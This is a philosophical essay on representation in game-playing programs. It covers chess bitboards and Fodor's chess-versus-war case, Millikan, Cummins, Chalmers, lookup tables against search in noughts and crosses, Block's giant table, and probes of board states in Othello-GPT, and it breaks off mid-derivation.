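Anyone who knows how Stockfish numbers its squares would take a White bitboard of 17 to mean that White has pieces on a1 and e1. If the bitboard is about the game, something must make this reading correct and others incorrect. It might be the bitboard's structure, its connection with the pieces on the board, or how the rest of the program uses it. In an ordinary chess program all three support the same reading, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. Philosophers have therefore invented cases in which they support different readings.

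### A chess program that might be about a war

The best-known case comes from Jerry Fodor's paper "Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother" (1978). A compiler translates the code programmers write into machine code, the instructions that the hardware carries out. Following a suggestion by the philosopher Georges Rey, Fodor imagined one program that plays chess and another that simulates the Six Day War of 1967. The two programs could compile into the same machine code. Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, quotes Fodor as saying that the machines' internal operations would then be "identical, step by step". A 17 in memory might mean White pieces on a1 and e1 in one machine, and armoured brigades in two sectors of the Sinai in the other.

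Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, describes Fodor's paper as an attack on artificial intelligence in general and procedural semantics in particular. Procedural semantics holds, roughly, that a sentence's meaning is the procedure a computer would compile it into. If that were true, a sentence about a rook and a sentence about a brigade would mean the same thing whenever they compiled into the same instructions. Fodor concluded that such a theory leaves out how language connects with the world.

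For his two programs to match in every run, the simulated armies would have to take turns, move one unit at a time (except in the equivalent of castling), and remove any enemy unit whose sector they entered. This would be a very poor simulation of the 1967 war, but it is possible. Rapaport mentions a real case that comes fairly close, a method for analysing X-ray data that also solves Sudoku puzzles after a few modifications.

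Some readings are easier to reject. In an example that Rapaport takes from the philosopher Michael Rescorla, a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers receives "115" and "20" and returns "5". This is correct in base 10. In base 13, the same numerals stand for 187 and 26, whose greatest common divisor is 1, so the answer is wrong on that reading. The readings in Fodor's case are harder to separate because the machine succeeds under both.

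### Any position whatever

Fodor's case, in which one record fits two subjects, is a problem for Cummins's view that a record represents whatever shares its structure. Millikan objects more broadly that, under a suitable interpretation, the record could stand for any chess position.

Her reason is that two things share a structure only once someone has specified their parts, which relations among the parts count, and which part of one goes with which part of the other. A paper map of Chicago has inked streets, but it also has blots, fibres and corners, all related to one another in countless ways. Mathematicians avoid the problem by specifying the parts and relations in advance, but nobody has done this for a piece of paper or a computer's memory. If we may pair bit patterns with positions however we like, we can pair the pattern that contains 17 with the opening position or with the last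 position of a famous game.

Millikan thinks the solution is to consider a whole system of possible representations instead of one at a time. A honeybee's dance tells other bees where to find nectar, and a single dance has little structure of its own. But if the bee turns the dance by 20 degrees, the direction it indicates turns by 20 degrees relative to the sun. This match holds across all the dances a bee might perform. Similarly, someone who reads 17 as the opening position must also read 16,777,232 as a position that a single legal move can reach from the opening. The same goes for every other record and move. This requirement is the update equation from earlier, used here to test a reading of the bits.

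A reader could still make an interpretation fit by doing the machine's work. Cummins (1989), in *Interpretational Semantics*, discusses someone who insists that an adding machine multiplies. If the person enters 2 and 2, the machine displays 4, which is also the product. But if the person enters 1 and 3, it displays 4 again, and the person has to interpret that as 3. To keep this up, the person has to ignore the display and do the multiplication. Cummins proposes that "the system has to do the work, not the interpretation function". He calls readings that meet this standard *direct*, but admits that he doesn't know how to define directness.

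### Whether a rock could hold the board

Two philosophers have used readings of this kind to argue that almost any object runs almost any program. Searle claimed that his wall runs a word processor. Hilary Putnam, who had once defended the idea that a mind is like a program, gave a more formal argument in *Representation and Reality* (1988). It concerns finite automata, abstract machines defined by a list of states and rules for moving between them.

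Suppose a chess program tries the rook on a4 and then takes the move back. The White bitboard goes from 17 to 16,777,232 and back to 17. Over the same three moments, a rock warming in the sun passes through three physical states, *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃. We can define the rock's state "17" as *r*₁ or *r*₃, and its state "16,777,232" as *r*₂. Under these definitions, the rock goes through the same sequence as the program. Since a rock never returns to exactly the same physical state, Putnam's method works for a sequence of any length.

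David Chalmers replied in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996) that running a program also depends on what *would* have happened in other circumstances. If the program had tried the rook on a7 instead, the number would have become 281,474,976,710,672. Putnam's labels cover only the three states the rock actually went through, so they give no reason to think the rock would have done anything similar.

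Chalmers found that this requirement was not enough. A rock containing a reliable clock and a dial with many settings would have enough possible histories to match any simple automaton that took no input. He therefore added that if a program's states have parts, each part must have its own physical counterpart, and each change must depend on the right parts. In a chess program, 64 separate memory cells hold the White bitboard. The cell for a4 has to turn on when a White piece moves there, whatever the other cells contain. A rock is extremely unlikely to have 64 parts that behave like this.

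This reply is convincing. Cummins's standard suggests that the rock seemed to play chess because whoever labelled its states had already worked out the sequence of positions. But Chalmers was explaining what it takes to run a program, not what a program is about. Two machines running the same machine code satisfy his conditions equally well, even if one is for chess and the other is for a war.

### The same program upside down

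Suppose a reading of the stored state must assign each bit to a fixed square and each code to a fixed kind of piece, and must map each of the program's updates to a legal chess move. These conditions rule out nearly all readings, and we can work out which ones remain.

A king moves one step in any direction, so squares that are neighbours under the usual reading must be neighbours under any other. Only eight arrangements of the squares keep the same neighbours, namely the four rotations of the board and their mirror images. Each can keep the colours or swap them, which makes sixteen readings. Pawns reduce the number to four, because White's pawns move up the board and Black's move down. A reading that keeps the colours can leave the board as it is or exchange left and right. One that swaps the colours must flip the board top to bottom, and may also exchange left and right. Castling reduces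 the number to two, because it starts with the king on the e-file, and exchanging left and right would put the king on the d-file.

The two survivors are the usual reading and one that swaps the colours and flips the board top to bottom. In binary, a square's number has six digits. The first three give the rank and the last three give the file. The number 56 is 111000, so combining it with a square's number by the bit-flipping operation ⊕ reverses the rank and leaves the file alone:

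$$i \rightarrow i \oplus 56$$

Bit 0 goes to 56, which is a8. Bit 4 goes to 60, which is e8, and bit 24 goes to 32, which is a5.

| In memory | Usual reading | Flipped reading |
|---|---|---|
| White bitboard is 17 | White has pieces on a1 and e1 | Black has pieces on a8 and e8 |
| Bit 60 of the Black bitboard is 1 | Black has a piece on e8 | White has a piece on e1 |
| 17 becomes 16,777,232 | White's rook goes from a1 to a4 | Black's rook goes from a8 to a5 |
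| The turn is "White" | White moves next | Black moves next |

Every legal move still maps to a legal move. If White castles by moving the king from e1 to c1 and the rook from a1 to d1, the flipped reading has Black castling from e8 to c8 and from a8 to d8, which the rules also allow. A White pawn's double step from e2 to e4 becomes a Black pawn's double step from e7 to e5. Writing σ for the flip, with *s* for a position and *m* for a legal move, as before, we have

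$$\sigma(s) \text{ after } \sigma(m) = \sigma(s \text{ after } m)$$

We get the same position whether we flip it before the move or after. Someone who reads all of the program's records and moves through σ will therefore find that the update equation still holds. The search also still makes sense, because a good score for White becomes a good score for Black. Stockfish's programmers use this symmetry to find bugs. Their code includes a debugging function that reverses the two sides, and if the evaluation treats them differently, it has a bug.

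One of today's rules, that White moves first, does separate the two readings. In the opening position, White's pieces and Black's face each other on the same files, so the flip leaves every piece where it was and changes only whose turn it is. Under the flipped reading, Black therefore starts every game. This is a very small difference, since White did not always move first until well into the nineteenth century, and a game that Black starts is otherwise the same.

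Even more readings fit as pieces leave the board. In the example, once the rook has moved to a4, nobody can castle and there are no pawns, so all sixteen combinations fit every move in the rest of the game. Knowing who moved first doesn't help at that point either. A shared structure can therefore reduce Millikan's "any chess position whatever" to a short list, but something else has to determine which of those positions the stored state is about.

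### What the record is connected to

The programmer's intention is not enough to settle which position the stored state is about because, as Cummins points out, intending something to represent is not the same as succeeding. A programmer may say that a data structure represents an opponent's hand in bridge, but if the program is a complete failure, she should say only that she meant it to. Similarly, a comment in the code that bit 0 stands for a8 would be a mistake if everything else in the program treated that bit as a1.

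Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, describe Fodor's later view as an attempt to combine the idea that the mind is a kind of computer with the idea that the content of its states consists only of causal or lawlike relations with the world.

Suppose two copies of a program play on electronic chessboards, which have a sensor under every square to detect the position and lights to show the program's chosen move. The first board's sensors and lights follow the usual numbering. An engineer has connected the second board's through the flip, so that the sensor under a8 controls bit 0 and Black's pieces control the White bitboard. The players at the second board have agreed that Black will start. Both copies now contain 17, and both play well. But at the second board, the number came from Black pieces on a8 and e8, and it goes out of date if one of them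 moves. It seems clear that 17 is about those pieces, although the two copies are identical inside.

Cummins argued in 1989 that this sort of appeal must fail. Two readings that share a structure pick out the same physical structure in the machine, so whatever produced or preserved it under one reading also did so under the other. He imagines two robots, one that "thinks" it is calculating a function on numbers and one that "thinks" it is modelling its surroundings. If the function and the surroundings have the same structure, the robots will be equally good at picking up trash. The argument is right about what happens inside the machine, but the causal view also covers causes outside it. A White rook on a1 turned on bit 0 at the first table, and a Black rook on a8 did so at the second. Similarly, trash can affect a robot's sensors, but numbers can't.

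Mistakes are still a problem for causal links, as they were with the cow and the horse. A stray magnet on a4 might set off the sensor there, but that shouldn't make bit 24 mean "a White piece or a magnet on a4". Fodor answered that the mistaken link depends on the correct one, but not the reverse. If the sensor stopped responding to pieces, it would stop responding to magnets too, but an engineer could make it ignore magnets and it would still detect pieces, so bit 24 is about pieces.

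This answer works less well for a fault that was there from the start. Suppose a factory swaps the wires from the sensors under a1 and h1 but connects the lights correctly. A White piece on a1 then always turns on bit 7 and never bit 0. The faulty link doesn't depend on a correct one, because there has never been one. A purely causal theory therefore seems to imply that bit 7 means a1 in this machine, and that its records are accurate. But the machine plays terribly, because when the rook is on a1, it lights up h1 and selects a move for a rook that isn't there.

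### How the program is built to read it

Millikan's own theory handles the swapped wires better because it starts from the consumer, the part of a system that uses a representation. On her account, the part that produces the representation has the job of making something the consumer can use. The consumer works by a particular *projection rule*, which pairs each possible representation with a possible state of the world. An animal's consumer got its rule from natural selection or learning. A representation is correct if it matches the world under that rule, because this match lets the consumer do its own job properly.

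In the faulty machine, the move generator and the lights treat bit 7 as h1. They would produce good moves if a rook were on h1. No rook is there, so the record is wrong, and this error explains the bad play.

Millikan uses the same idea against Cummins, who holds that a record can be correct even if it is upside down for the part that has to use it. She finds this peculiar, because the record could then be correct while the system that relies on it breaks down. For example, suppose the sensors and lights work normally and the program is choosing White's move, with the king on e1 and the rook on a1. Just before the search begins, a fault flips the record and swaps the colours. The record still has the same structure as the position. But a program that looks one move ahead with Shannon's formula, which rated a7 the best square for the rook before the flip, would now light up a8 and a2 for a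 rook move by Black. Millikan can say that the record was wrong, whereas Cummins would apparently have to say that it was right and that the program failed to use it properly.

However, the consumer has to include the lights and the player who follows them, as well as the move generator. The generators at the two tables with electronic boards are identical, and each does its job equally well under either reading. If the consumer were only the generator, Millikan's theory could not explain why 17 is about White's pieces at one table and Black's at the other. With the lights and the player included, the theory can distinguish the tables, because the moves at the second table succeed because Black has pieces on a8 and e8.

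Shea's requirement that a system exploit a correspondence leads to a similar result. The requirement easily excludes a reading that pairs 17 with the last position of some famous game, because the program doesn't use that pairing. It has more trouble with the flip, because when the generator adds 8 to a square's number to advance a pawn, it exploits a relation that matters in chess under both readings, up the board for White or down the board for Black. To choose between them, we have to ask which game the program's task belongs to.

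Consumers matter most in the search, because causes alone can't explain what the records made there are about. The same move generator reads the search records and the record of the current position, and it treats bit 24 the same way in both. Causal links with the board settle what the bits stand for in the record of the actual game, and the shared move generator extends that meaning to records of positions that have never occurred. Causes and consumers together seem to explain what the records are about better than either could alone.

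Fodor's war simulation is a harder case than his chess program. A chess program receives moves from a game in progress, but a simulation of a past war receives nothing from the war, and its output doesn't affect the war. People connect it to the 1967 war by reading reports, choosing the starting positions, and interpreting the results. If the two programs did share their machine code, the simulation would depend much more on people's intentions for its subject than the chess program would.

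### When the game is inside the machine

The record of a position doesn't identify a game, even once we have settled which squares the bits stand for. Two ordinary programs playing at different tables may hold exactly the same bits if their games have reached the same position. Millikan notes that nothing in a record indicates which actual position it is supposed to describe, and that a program could move the record to another place in memory to stand for "the last game position but one". In Cummins's terms, the position a record is supposed to describe is its target. If a program is connected to a physical board, we can usually find the game by following the wires. When two programs play each other without a board outside the computer, it is less clear what their records are about.

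In *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), the philosopher John Haugeland calls chess a formal game, meaning that it doesn't depend on what the pieces are made of. Wealthy people could play it with radio-controlled helicopters on 64 rooftops. All that matters is which kind of piece is on which square, and players can tell this with certainty, because a knight slightly off-centre is still on its square. In billiards, by contrast, moving a ball a few millimetres changes the next shot, and a game without balls of some kind would not be billiards.

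If helicopters can serve as chess pieces, memory cells should be able to as well. Fodor's example pairs a simulated war with a simulated game of chess, and the two differ in an important way. Nobody dies in the simulated war, but the simulated game seems to be a game of chess. Rapaport raises the issue in passing when he asks whether Fodor's computer simulates a game or actually plays one.

Suppose two copies of Stockfish play a match, and a third program passes moves between them and keeps the official record. Each copy also keeps its own record, which can be wrong if a message goes missing. There is no wooden board that the official record could fail to match, so one might say that this record is the position rather than a representation of it.

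This is only partly right. If a memory fault clears bit 0 in the official record, White has not lost a rook, because no move captured it. Similarly, if a player's sleeve knocks a rook off a wooden board, the players put it back, because the position depends on the moves they have made. Like the wooden board, the official record is where the game takes place, but it also represents the position, in the sense that it can fail to match the position the moves have produced.

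Suppose one program plays both sides of a game on a single board in memory, and also tries out moves on that board when it searches. These count as trials, not moves in the game, because the program takes them back and never adds them to the list of moves played. The pattern in memory is therefore not automatically the position of the game. If it were, every trial would be a move.

By Haugeland's standard, the pattern 16,777,232, together with the rest of the record, is still a real chess position, just as the arrangement of pieces on a player's spare board is. It can also represent something else. A test patch of paint on a wall really is blue, and it also shows the owner how the whole wall would look. Likewise, the record made during a search represents the position that would follow if the rook went to a4, and a faulty update would make that representation wrong.

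## Lookup tables, move lists and boards compared

A program might keep a perfectly accurate record of the position and barely use it, while another plays just as well without storing a board. So knowing what a record is about isn't enough to tell whether it is a model. Comparing programs that make the same moves but store different things is one way to find out what a model has that a mere record lacks. Some of these programs would be too large ever to build for chess, but all of them would fit on an ordinary computer for noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe).

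### Six programs that play alike

The squares are numbered from 0 to 8, left to right and top to bottom, so the centre is 4. X moves first. *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees* (Lomont, 2024) counts 549,946 sequences of moves, including the empty sequence before the game starts.

This is easy to check. There are 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 15,120 sequences of five moves. X has already won in 1,440 of them, since there are eight winning lines, six orders in which X can fill one, and 30 ways for O to make two moves elsewhere. The other 13,680 can each continue in four ways, which gives 54,720 sequences of six moves. Continuing like this to the ninth move gives

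$$1 + 9 + 72 + 504 + 3{,}024 + 15{,}120 + 54{,}720 + 148{,}176 + 200{,}448 + 127{,}872 = 549{,}946$$

Of these, 255,168 are finished games, so the other 294,778 need a reply. Many sequences lead to the same position, and players can reach only 5,478 positions.

Suppose X takes 4, O takes 0, and X takes 2. X now threatens to complete the diagonal 2, 4, 6, so O has to play 6. Lomont's code writes a position as a single number, in which square *n* adds 3ⁿ if X holds it and twice that if O does. This position is 2 + 9 + 81 = 92. Here are six programs that could all reply with 6:

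- The *history table* keeps the sequence 4, 0, 2 and looks up the reply stored for exactly that sequence.
- The *position table* keeps the number 92 and looks up the reply stored for it. The sequence 2, 0, 4 leads to the same entry.
- The *move list* also keeps the sequence but has no table. A routine works out from the list who holds each square, then applies fixed rules such as "block a line".
- The *unread board* gets its replies from a history table. It also updates a board after every move, but no part of the program reads it.
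- The *legality board* has stored rankings of the squares for different stages of the game. It plays the highest-ranked square that its board shows as empty.
- The *search board* updates a copy of its board for each possible reply, follows the game to its end, and chooses by minimax.

Programmers could make all six programs choose the same moves in every game by filling in the tables and rankings, and writing the rules, to match the search board's moves.

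Suppose someone moves the stored X from square 2 to square 1, while the real X stays where it is. The stored number changes from 92 to 2 + 3 + 81 = 86. In this record, X threatens to complete the column 1, 4, 7, so a program that relies on it should play 7. The program would then lose the real game, because X would play 6. The history table and the move list don't store pieces, so the equivalent change is to replace the 2 in their sequence with a 1.

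| Program | What matches the game | What uses the match | Position nobody stored | Merely possible positions | Reply after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History table | Sequences of moves | The search for an entry | No reply | Not used | 7 |
| Position table | Squares and marks | The search for an entry | No reply | Not used | 7 |
| Move list | Moves, and squares indirectly | The rules of play | Replies | Not used | 7 |
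| Unread board | Squares and marks | Nothing | Records it, to no effect | Not used | 6 |
| Legality board | Squares and marks | The check for empty squares | Finds legal moves, but may choose badly | Not used | 6 |
| Search board | Squares, marks and moves | The search | Replies | Used | 7 |

### What moving a stored piece can show

Researchers test neural networks in much the same way, by changing an internal state and seeing whether the output changes to match. The unread board fails this test, but both tables pass it, so passing isn't enough to show that a program searches or has anything like a model of the rules.

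The position table passes because 86 is another of its entries. Moving a stored X or O to an empty square always gives another entry, as long as neither player has three in a row before or after the change. The players could have reached the new position by making the same marks in some other order.

Adding a piece is a better test. Adding an X on square 8 changes the number to 92 + 6,561 = 6,653. X now has three marks and O has one, which is impossible in a legal game, so the position table has no entry. The search board still works if it treats the position as O's turn. It finds that X threatens both 5 and 6 and that O cannot block both. Of the 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to mark the nine squares or leave them empty, only 6,046 have the right numbers of Xs and Os, and 568 of those could arise only if play continued after a win.

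A programmer could store a reply for all 19,683 arrangements, and the table would pass this test too. The two programs would still go wrong in different ways. If someone corrupts the entry for 92, the table makes a mistake only in that position. If someone deletes the diagonal 2, 4, 6 from the search board's list of winning lines, it may misjudge every position where that diagonal matters. The search board can deal with positions that nobody stored because it works out all its replies from the same few parts.

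### Tables that play real endings

Real position tables have existed for chess endings since the 1970s. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* describes one that M. R. B. Clarke reported in 1977 for a king and pawn against a king. It had 98,304 entries (24 × 64 × 64), presumably because each king can stand on 64 squares and the pawn on 48, half of which mirror the other half. Around the same time, Kenneth Thompson of Bell Labs made a table of about 4 million entries for a king and queen against a king and rook.

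At a conference in Toronto in 1977, a program used Thompson's table to defend the weaker side against two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day. They repeatedly failed to win with the queen, which masters can ordinarily do against human opponents. They wanted to know the ideas behind the defence, but Thompson could not explain them and the program could not produce an explanation. Donald Michie, a British researcher in artificial intelligence, described the problem as the lack of a "conceptual interface". The table contained a perfect reply for every position but did not represent aims such as driving a king to the edge.

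As van Emden and Vellino point out, one could print such a table like a telephone directory and play perfectly from it without knowing why any of the moves were good. By contrast, a program that searches the whole ending has rules that are easy to understand, but no person could carry out the search. Other programs group positions by their features and store a move for each group, or divide the ending into smaller goals and search for each separately. These programs use less memory than the full table and less calculation than the full search.

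Lomont's work on noughts and crosses shows how the game's structure can make a table smaller. Many positions are rotations or reflections of one another, so the 5,478 positions reduce to 765. A program also doesn't need entries for positions that its own choices avoid. Lomont's final table has 96 entries, and a program using it never loses, whether it moves first or second. The program has to rotate or reflect the board until it matches a stored position, look up the reply, and convert that reply back to the original board. It therefore relies on the layout of the squares much more than the full table does.

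The tablebases that chess engines use today store outcomes and distances instead of moves. To choose a move, an engine makes each legal move on its board, looks up the resulting position, and takes the move back, then compares the results. The table replaces the deeper part of the search, but the engine still uses its board to try positions that may never occur in the game. A tablebase that stored a move for each position would make these trials unnecessary.

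### Block's argument about a giant table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that a big enough lookup table could pass for an intelligent being without being intelligent. He defended what he calls psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. If he is right, two systems could behave alike in every possible situation even if only one of them was intelligent.

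Block's example is a history table for conversation. Programmers list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side replies sensibly. They might use the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. After the person's next sentence, it picks again from the conversations that match everything typed so far. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the intelligence it shows is that of its programmers.

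Block thinks a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could have intelligence of its own, even though people programmed it, so his argument does not deny intelligence to every computer. But if his table produces a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares the table to a man called Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves on the other board. Jones seems to play brilliantly to anyone who does not know he is copying.

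Block adds that the table would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident, rather than copying, had produced it, because its processing would be just as simple. Dretske, by contrast, holds that a state's history can determine whether its meaning is its own.

Many people's first objection is to the table's size. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred sentences. This gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so the machine only needs to be logically possible. Van Emden and Vellino object similarly to Searle's Chinese room, which they treat as a lookup table. They argue that Turing proposed his test for machines that people could build, so a machine that could exist only in imagination is irrelevant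 to it.

Dennett suggested a more careful version in his comments on Block's paper at a 1978 conference. He proposed that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion, in which every extra step multiplies the resources needed. Block replied that this concedes his main point, since it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside. He also found the proposal ambiguous. Human beings may not count as intelligent if a system must avoid the explosion altogether, but some version of the lookup table might count if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough.

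Block's first reply seems right to me to be decisive against anyone who wants to judge by behaviour alone.

Noughts and crosses also supports him. A history table for the game is small enough to build, yet it seems no more intelligent than the table for conversation.

The argument is less helpful about models. The search board isn't obviously intelligent either, and Block admits that he can't say what the "richness" of intelligent processing consists of. Even without intelligence, a record can be wrong about the game, as in the chess room.

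Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) note in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that a program could predict every board state in noughts and crosses from a table of move sequences. But they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

### Why matching structure is not enough

A history table can share the game's structure, so a lack of shared structure doesn't explain this verdict. Block describes a version of his machine that stores its answers as a branching tree. For noughts and crosses, each branch would correspond to a move and each branching point to a sequence of moves, and the program would follow the matching branches as the game went on. This tree is a more complete copy of the game's possibilities than any of the boards.

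The tree does not connect entries for the same position. The sequences 4, 0, 2 and 2, 0, 4 lead to different places in it, so someone has to store the reply 6 in both. The program also never follows a branch to see where it leads before choosing a move. If the tree recorded who won each finished game, a program could do this and choose the best branch. It would then be using the tree to try out moves, and it would be much harder to deny that the tree was a model.

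The move list raises a related difficulty, because the update equation from earlier holds for it automatically if we count positions with different histories as different. The program updates the list by adding the new move to the end. This would work for any game, even one whose rules the program didn't contain, so the routine that reads the list has to apply the rules to work out the position.

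In noughts and crosses, that work is very easy, because marks never move. Let *x* be 1 if move number *t* was on square *n*, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$b_n = \sum_t (-1)^{t+1}\, x_{t,n}$$

is 1 if X holds square *n*, −1 if O holds it, and 0 if it is empty. For the sequence 4, 0, 2, this gives 1 for squares 2 and 4 and −1 for square 0.

Li and colleagues say that an internal state contains a world model if a simple enough function, such as a weighted sum, can extract a simplified picture of the world from it. By that standard, the move list already contains a model of the board. They therefore add that a network has *learned* a world model only if no equally simple function can extract the same picture from its input. A network given noughts and crosses moves in this form would fail that condition, no matter how clearly its activations recorded the board.

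No such sum works for chess, because pieces move and capture one another. To find out what stands on a4, a program has to find the last move to that square and trace the piece back to its starting square. A chess move list is better described as something a program could build a model from. But a routine could also append unplayed moves to the list and work out their consequences. The list would then do everything the search board does, in a less convenient format.

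### Boards that do very little

The unread board matches the position exactly but doesn't affect the program's play. Li and colleagues describe the same possibility in a neural network, where one part of an internal state could contain a world model while the output depends only on another part. They reserve the term *causal* for world models that affect the output.

Philosophers would describe the unread board in different ways. On Millikan's theory, a representation needs a consumer, and this board has none, so it represents nothing. On Cummins's theory, the board has content because it shares the structure of a position. But it has no target, because no other part of the program treats it as the current position or as anything else, so it can't be in error. Dretske could say that the board can be wrong, as a fuel gauge can, because the programmer gave it the job of tracking the game. If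 the programmer prints the board to look for a bug, it becomes useful to her, but the program still doesn't use it.

The program with the legality board does use part of the board's record. Suppose the first three moves are 4, 0, 2 and O replies with 6. O now threatens the column 0, 3, 6, and the program ranks 3 first and 5 second for its next turn. If X fails to block the column, square 3 is empty and O wins there. If X plays 3, the board marks it as occupied, so the program plays 5, which blocks X's row 3, 4, 5. A history table would need five entries to cover what the program handles with one ranking and a check for empty squares.

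If someone changes the stored X on square 3 to an O, the program still plays 5, because it never checks whose mark is there. If someone moves the stored X to square 8 in the record, the program tries to play on square 3, where X has already played. On a consumer-based theory of meaning, the record therefore seems to mean only that a square is occupied, even though the programmer used different codes for X and O. A chess program that read its board only to find legal moves would use much more of the stored information, because legal moves depend on the kind and colour of each piece.

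### Maps, orreries and simulators

In *Language Models as World Models* (2024), MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas argues that being a model is a matter of degree, and compares three models of the solar system. A map can show how much farther Saturn is from the Sun than Mercury is, and many other facts that nobody had to write down in a lookup table, but it can't show where the planets will be in three weeks. An orrery, a mechanical model that moves the planets when someone turns a crank, can show that. But its gears fix the orbits, so it can't show what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places. A simulator that calculates the forces between the bodies can, though it takes more computation and more work to set up.

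Andreas ranks models by the questions they can answer and by how much work the user has to do to get the answers. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes a blog post in which he set out the same scale. In her account, a fixed lookup table is at the bottom and may not count as a model at all. She also points out that maps and orreries are useful only to someone who can read them, and asks what the user is when the model is inside a brain or a machine. For the six programs, the user is whatever routine reads the record.

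The legality board uses its record as a map. The number 92 in the position table is also a map, but it is used only to look up a stored answer. The search board can follow many courses of play, whereas an orrery or the plant's clock can follow only one. It can even start from 6,653, a position that no game could produce. It is therefore close to a simulator, though this is a modest achievement because the game's rules fit in a sentence or two.

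Andreas also uses the map to explain why editing part of a model by hand can have disappointing results. He compares it to cutting out a piece of a map, pasting it somewhere else, and expecting the map to stay consistent. Stockfish would have this problem because it stores the position in several forms. If someone changed only the White bitboard from 17 to 16,777,232, the rook bitboard and the array would still have the rook on a1. The key would also be out of date, so the program might reuse a stored result for the old position. Its next move might then suit neither position, even though the model it searches with works well when nobody edits it.

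Andreas's scale seems right about how much a model can do, but there is still a fairly sharp line between programs that compare merely possible positions and programs that don't. A program that looks one move ahead already compares such positions, so it already has a model. Looking further ahead makes that model more useful.

Whether this line is also where models begin depends on the definition of a world model. Quanta Magazine describes one as a representation that a system can use to evaluate decisions before acting on them. Only the search board fits this description. Li and colleagues deliberately don't require a world model to predict the results of actions, so the legality board could qualify, at least as a model of which squares are occupied. Marcus, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, uses the term for the data structures in which ordinary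 software keeps track of things, such as the locations of characters in a video game. This would include the legality board and perhaps even the unread board.

The philosophical theories disagree most about the position table. For Cummins, its record represents the position because the program uses it as the current position. Someone who requires strong decoupling would call it a stored key, because the program never uses it for a position that has not arisen. Dennett would count the position table and the search board as the same believer, like the two programs in the rook ending, while Searle would say that both have only derived meaning. The search board is the only case that every theory that allows models in machines accepts, though Egan would still describe its squares and marks as a gloss on the calculation.

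## Board positions found inside neural networks

Programmers designed all the board records discussed so far and decided which bit would stand for which square. Since 2022, researchers have looked for similar records in networks that received only lists of moves. No source code shows which activations stand for which squares, or whether any do, so researchers use two tools. A *probe* is a simple function that they train to read a chosen fact, such as the colour of the disc on a square, from a network's activations. An *intervention* is a change they make to the activations to see whether the network's output changes as the probe's reading predicts.

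### A network that sees only moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used Othello, which has simpler rules than chess but still far too many possible games to memorise. Two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap one or more enemy discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour.

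The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. If Black opens with C5, the white disc on D5 turns black, and White can reply at C4, C6 or E6. If White chooses C6, the disc on D5 turns white again. The list of moves is now C5, C6. D5 isn't in the list, so finding that disc's colour requires working out what each move flipped.

The network, Othello-GPT, is a small version of the kind of network behind many chatbots, which takes a sequence and predicts the next item. Its input is a list of moves, each written as a code for one of the 60 squares that are empty at the start. The codes are arbitrary, so they don't show that C4 is next to C5. The network has eight layers, each of which produces 512 activations for every move in the list. It learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and its only task was to predict the next move.

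In new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A copy trained on a much smaller set of championship games predicted an illegal move 5.17% of the time.

A history table like the one for noughts and crosses could also make legal predictions, but only for sequences stored in it. To test this explanation, the researchers removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, and trained the network again. Its error rate was still only 0.02% on sequences that were not in its training data. Different sequences can lead to the same position, so some of the test positions may have occurred in training. But the network never receives a position, so it could not use a table of positions without first working out the position from the moves.

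### Reading the board with a probe

To train a probe, researchers run the finished network on many games and save the activations of one layer after each move. An ordinary Othello program supplies the true contents of every square. The researchers then adjust the probe, without changing the network, to predict those contents from the activations as accurately as possible. Finally, they test the probe on positions it was not trained on.

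The simplest probes are linear. For each square, a linear probe multiplies the 512 activations by weights and adds up the results to get a score for each of three answers: black, white and empty. Writing *x* for the activations and *W* for the weights, the probabilities are

$$p = \text{softmax}(Wx)$$

Softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 0 and −1 become about 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%.

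Linear probes did badly on Othello-GPT, getting at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer. Always answering "empty" would be wrong for about 47% of squares, the share with a disc on them. Someone who knew which squares were empty and tossed a coin for the colour of each disc would get about half of those wrong, or 23.5% of all squares. The linear probes were therefore hardly better than a coin toss at telling the colours apart.

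A slightly more complex probe, with one extra layer, was wrong about only 1.7% of squares at the network's best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about more than 25% of squares when trained on a network with random weights. The researchers concluded that the trained network encodes the board, but not in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), so its encoding of a black disc changes every turn. With these labels, linear probes identified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. With the labels "black" and "white", which earlier linear probes had used, they never did better than 75%.

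A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let *t* be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, and let *m* be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A disc is black when the product *tm* is 1 and white when it is −1. Suppose a linear probe could find the colour from a weighted sum *at* + *bm* + *c* that is positive for black and negative for white. The two cases with a black disc give

$$a + b + c > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad -a - b + c > 0$$

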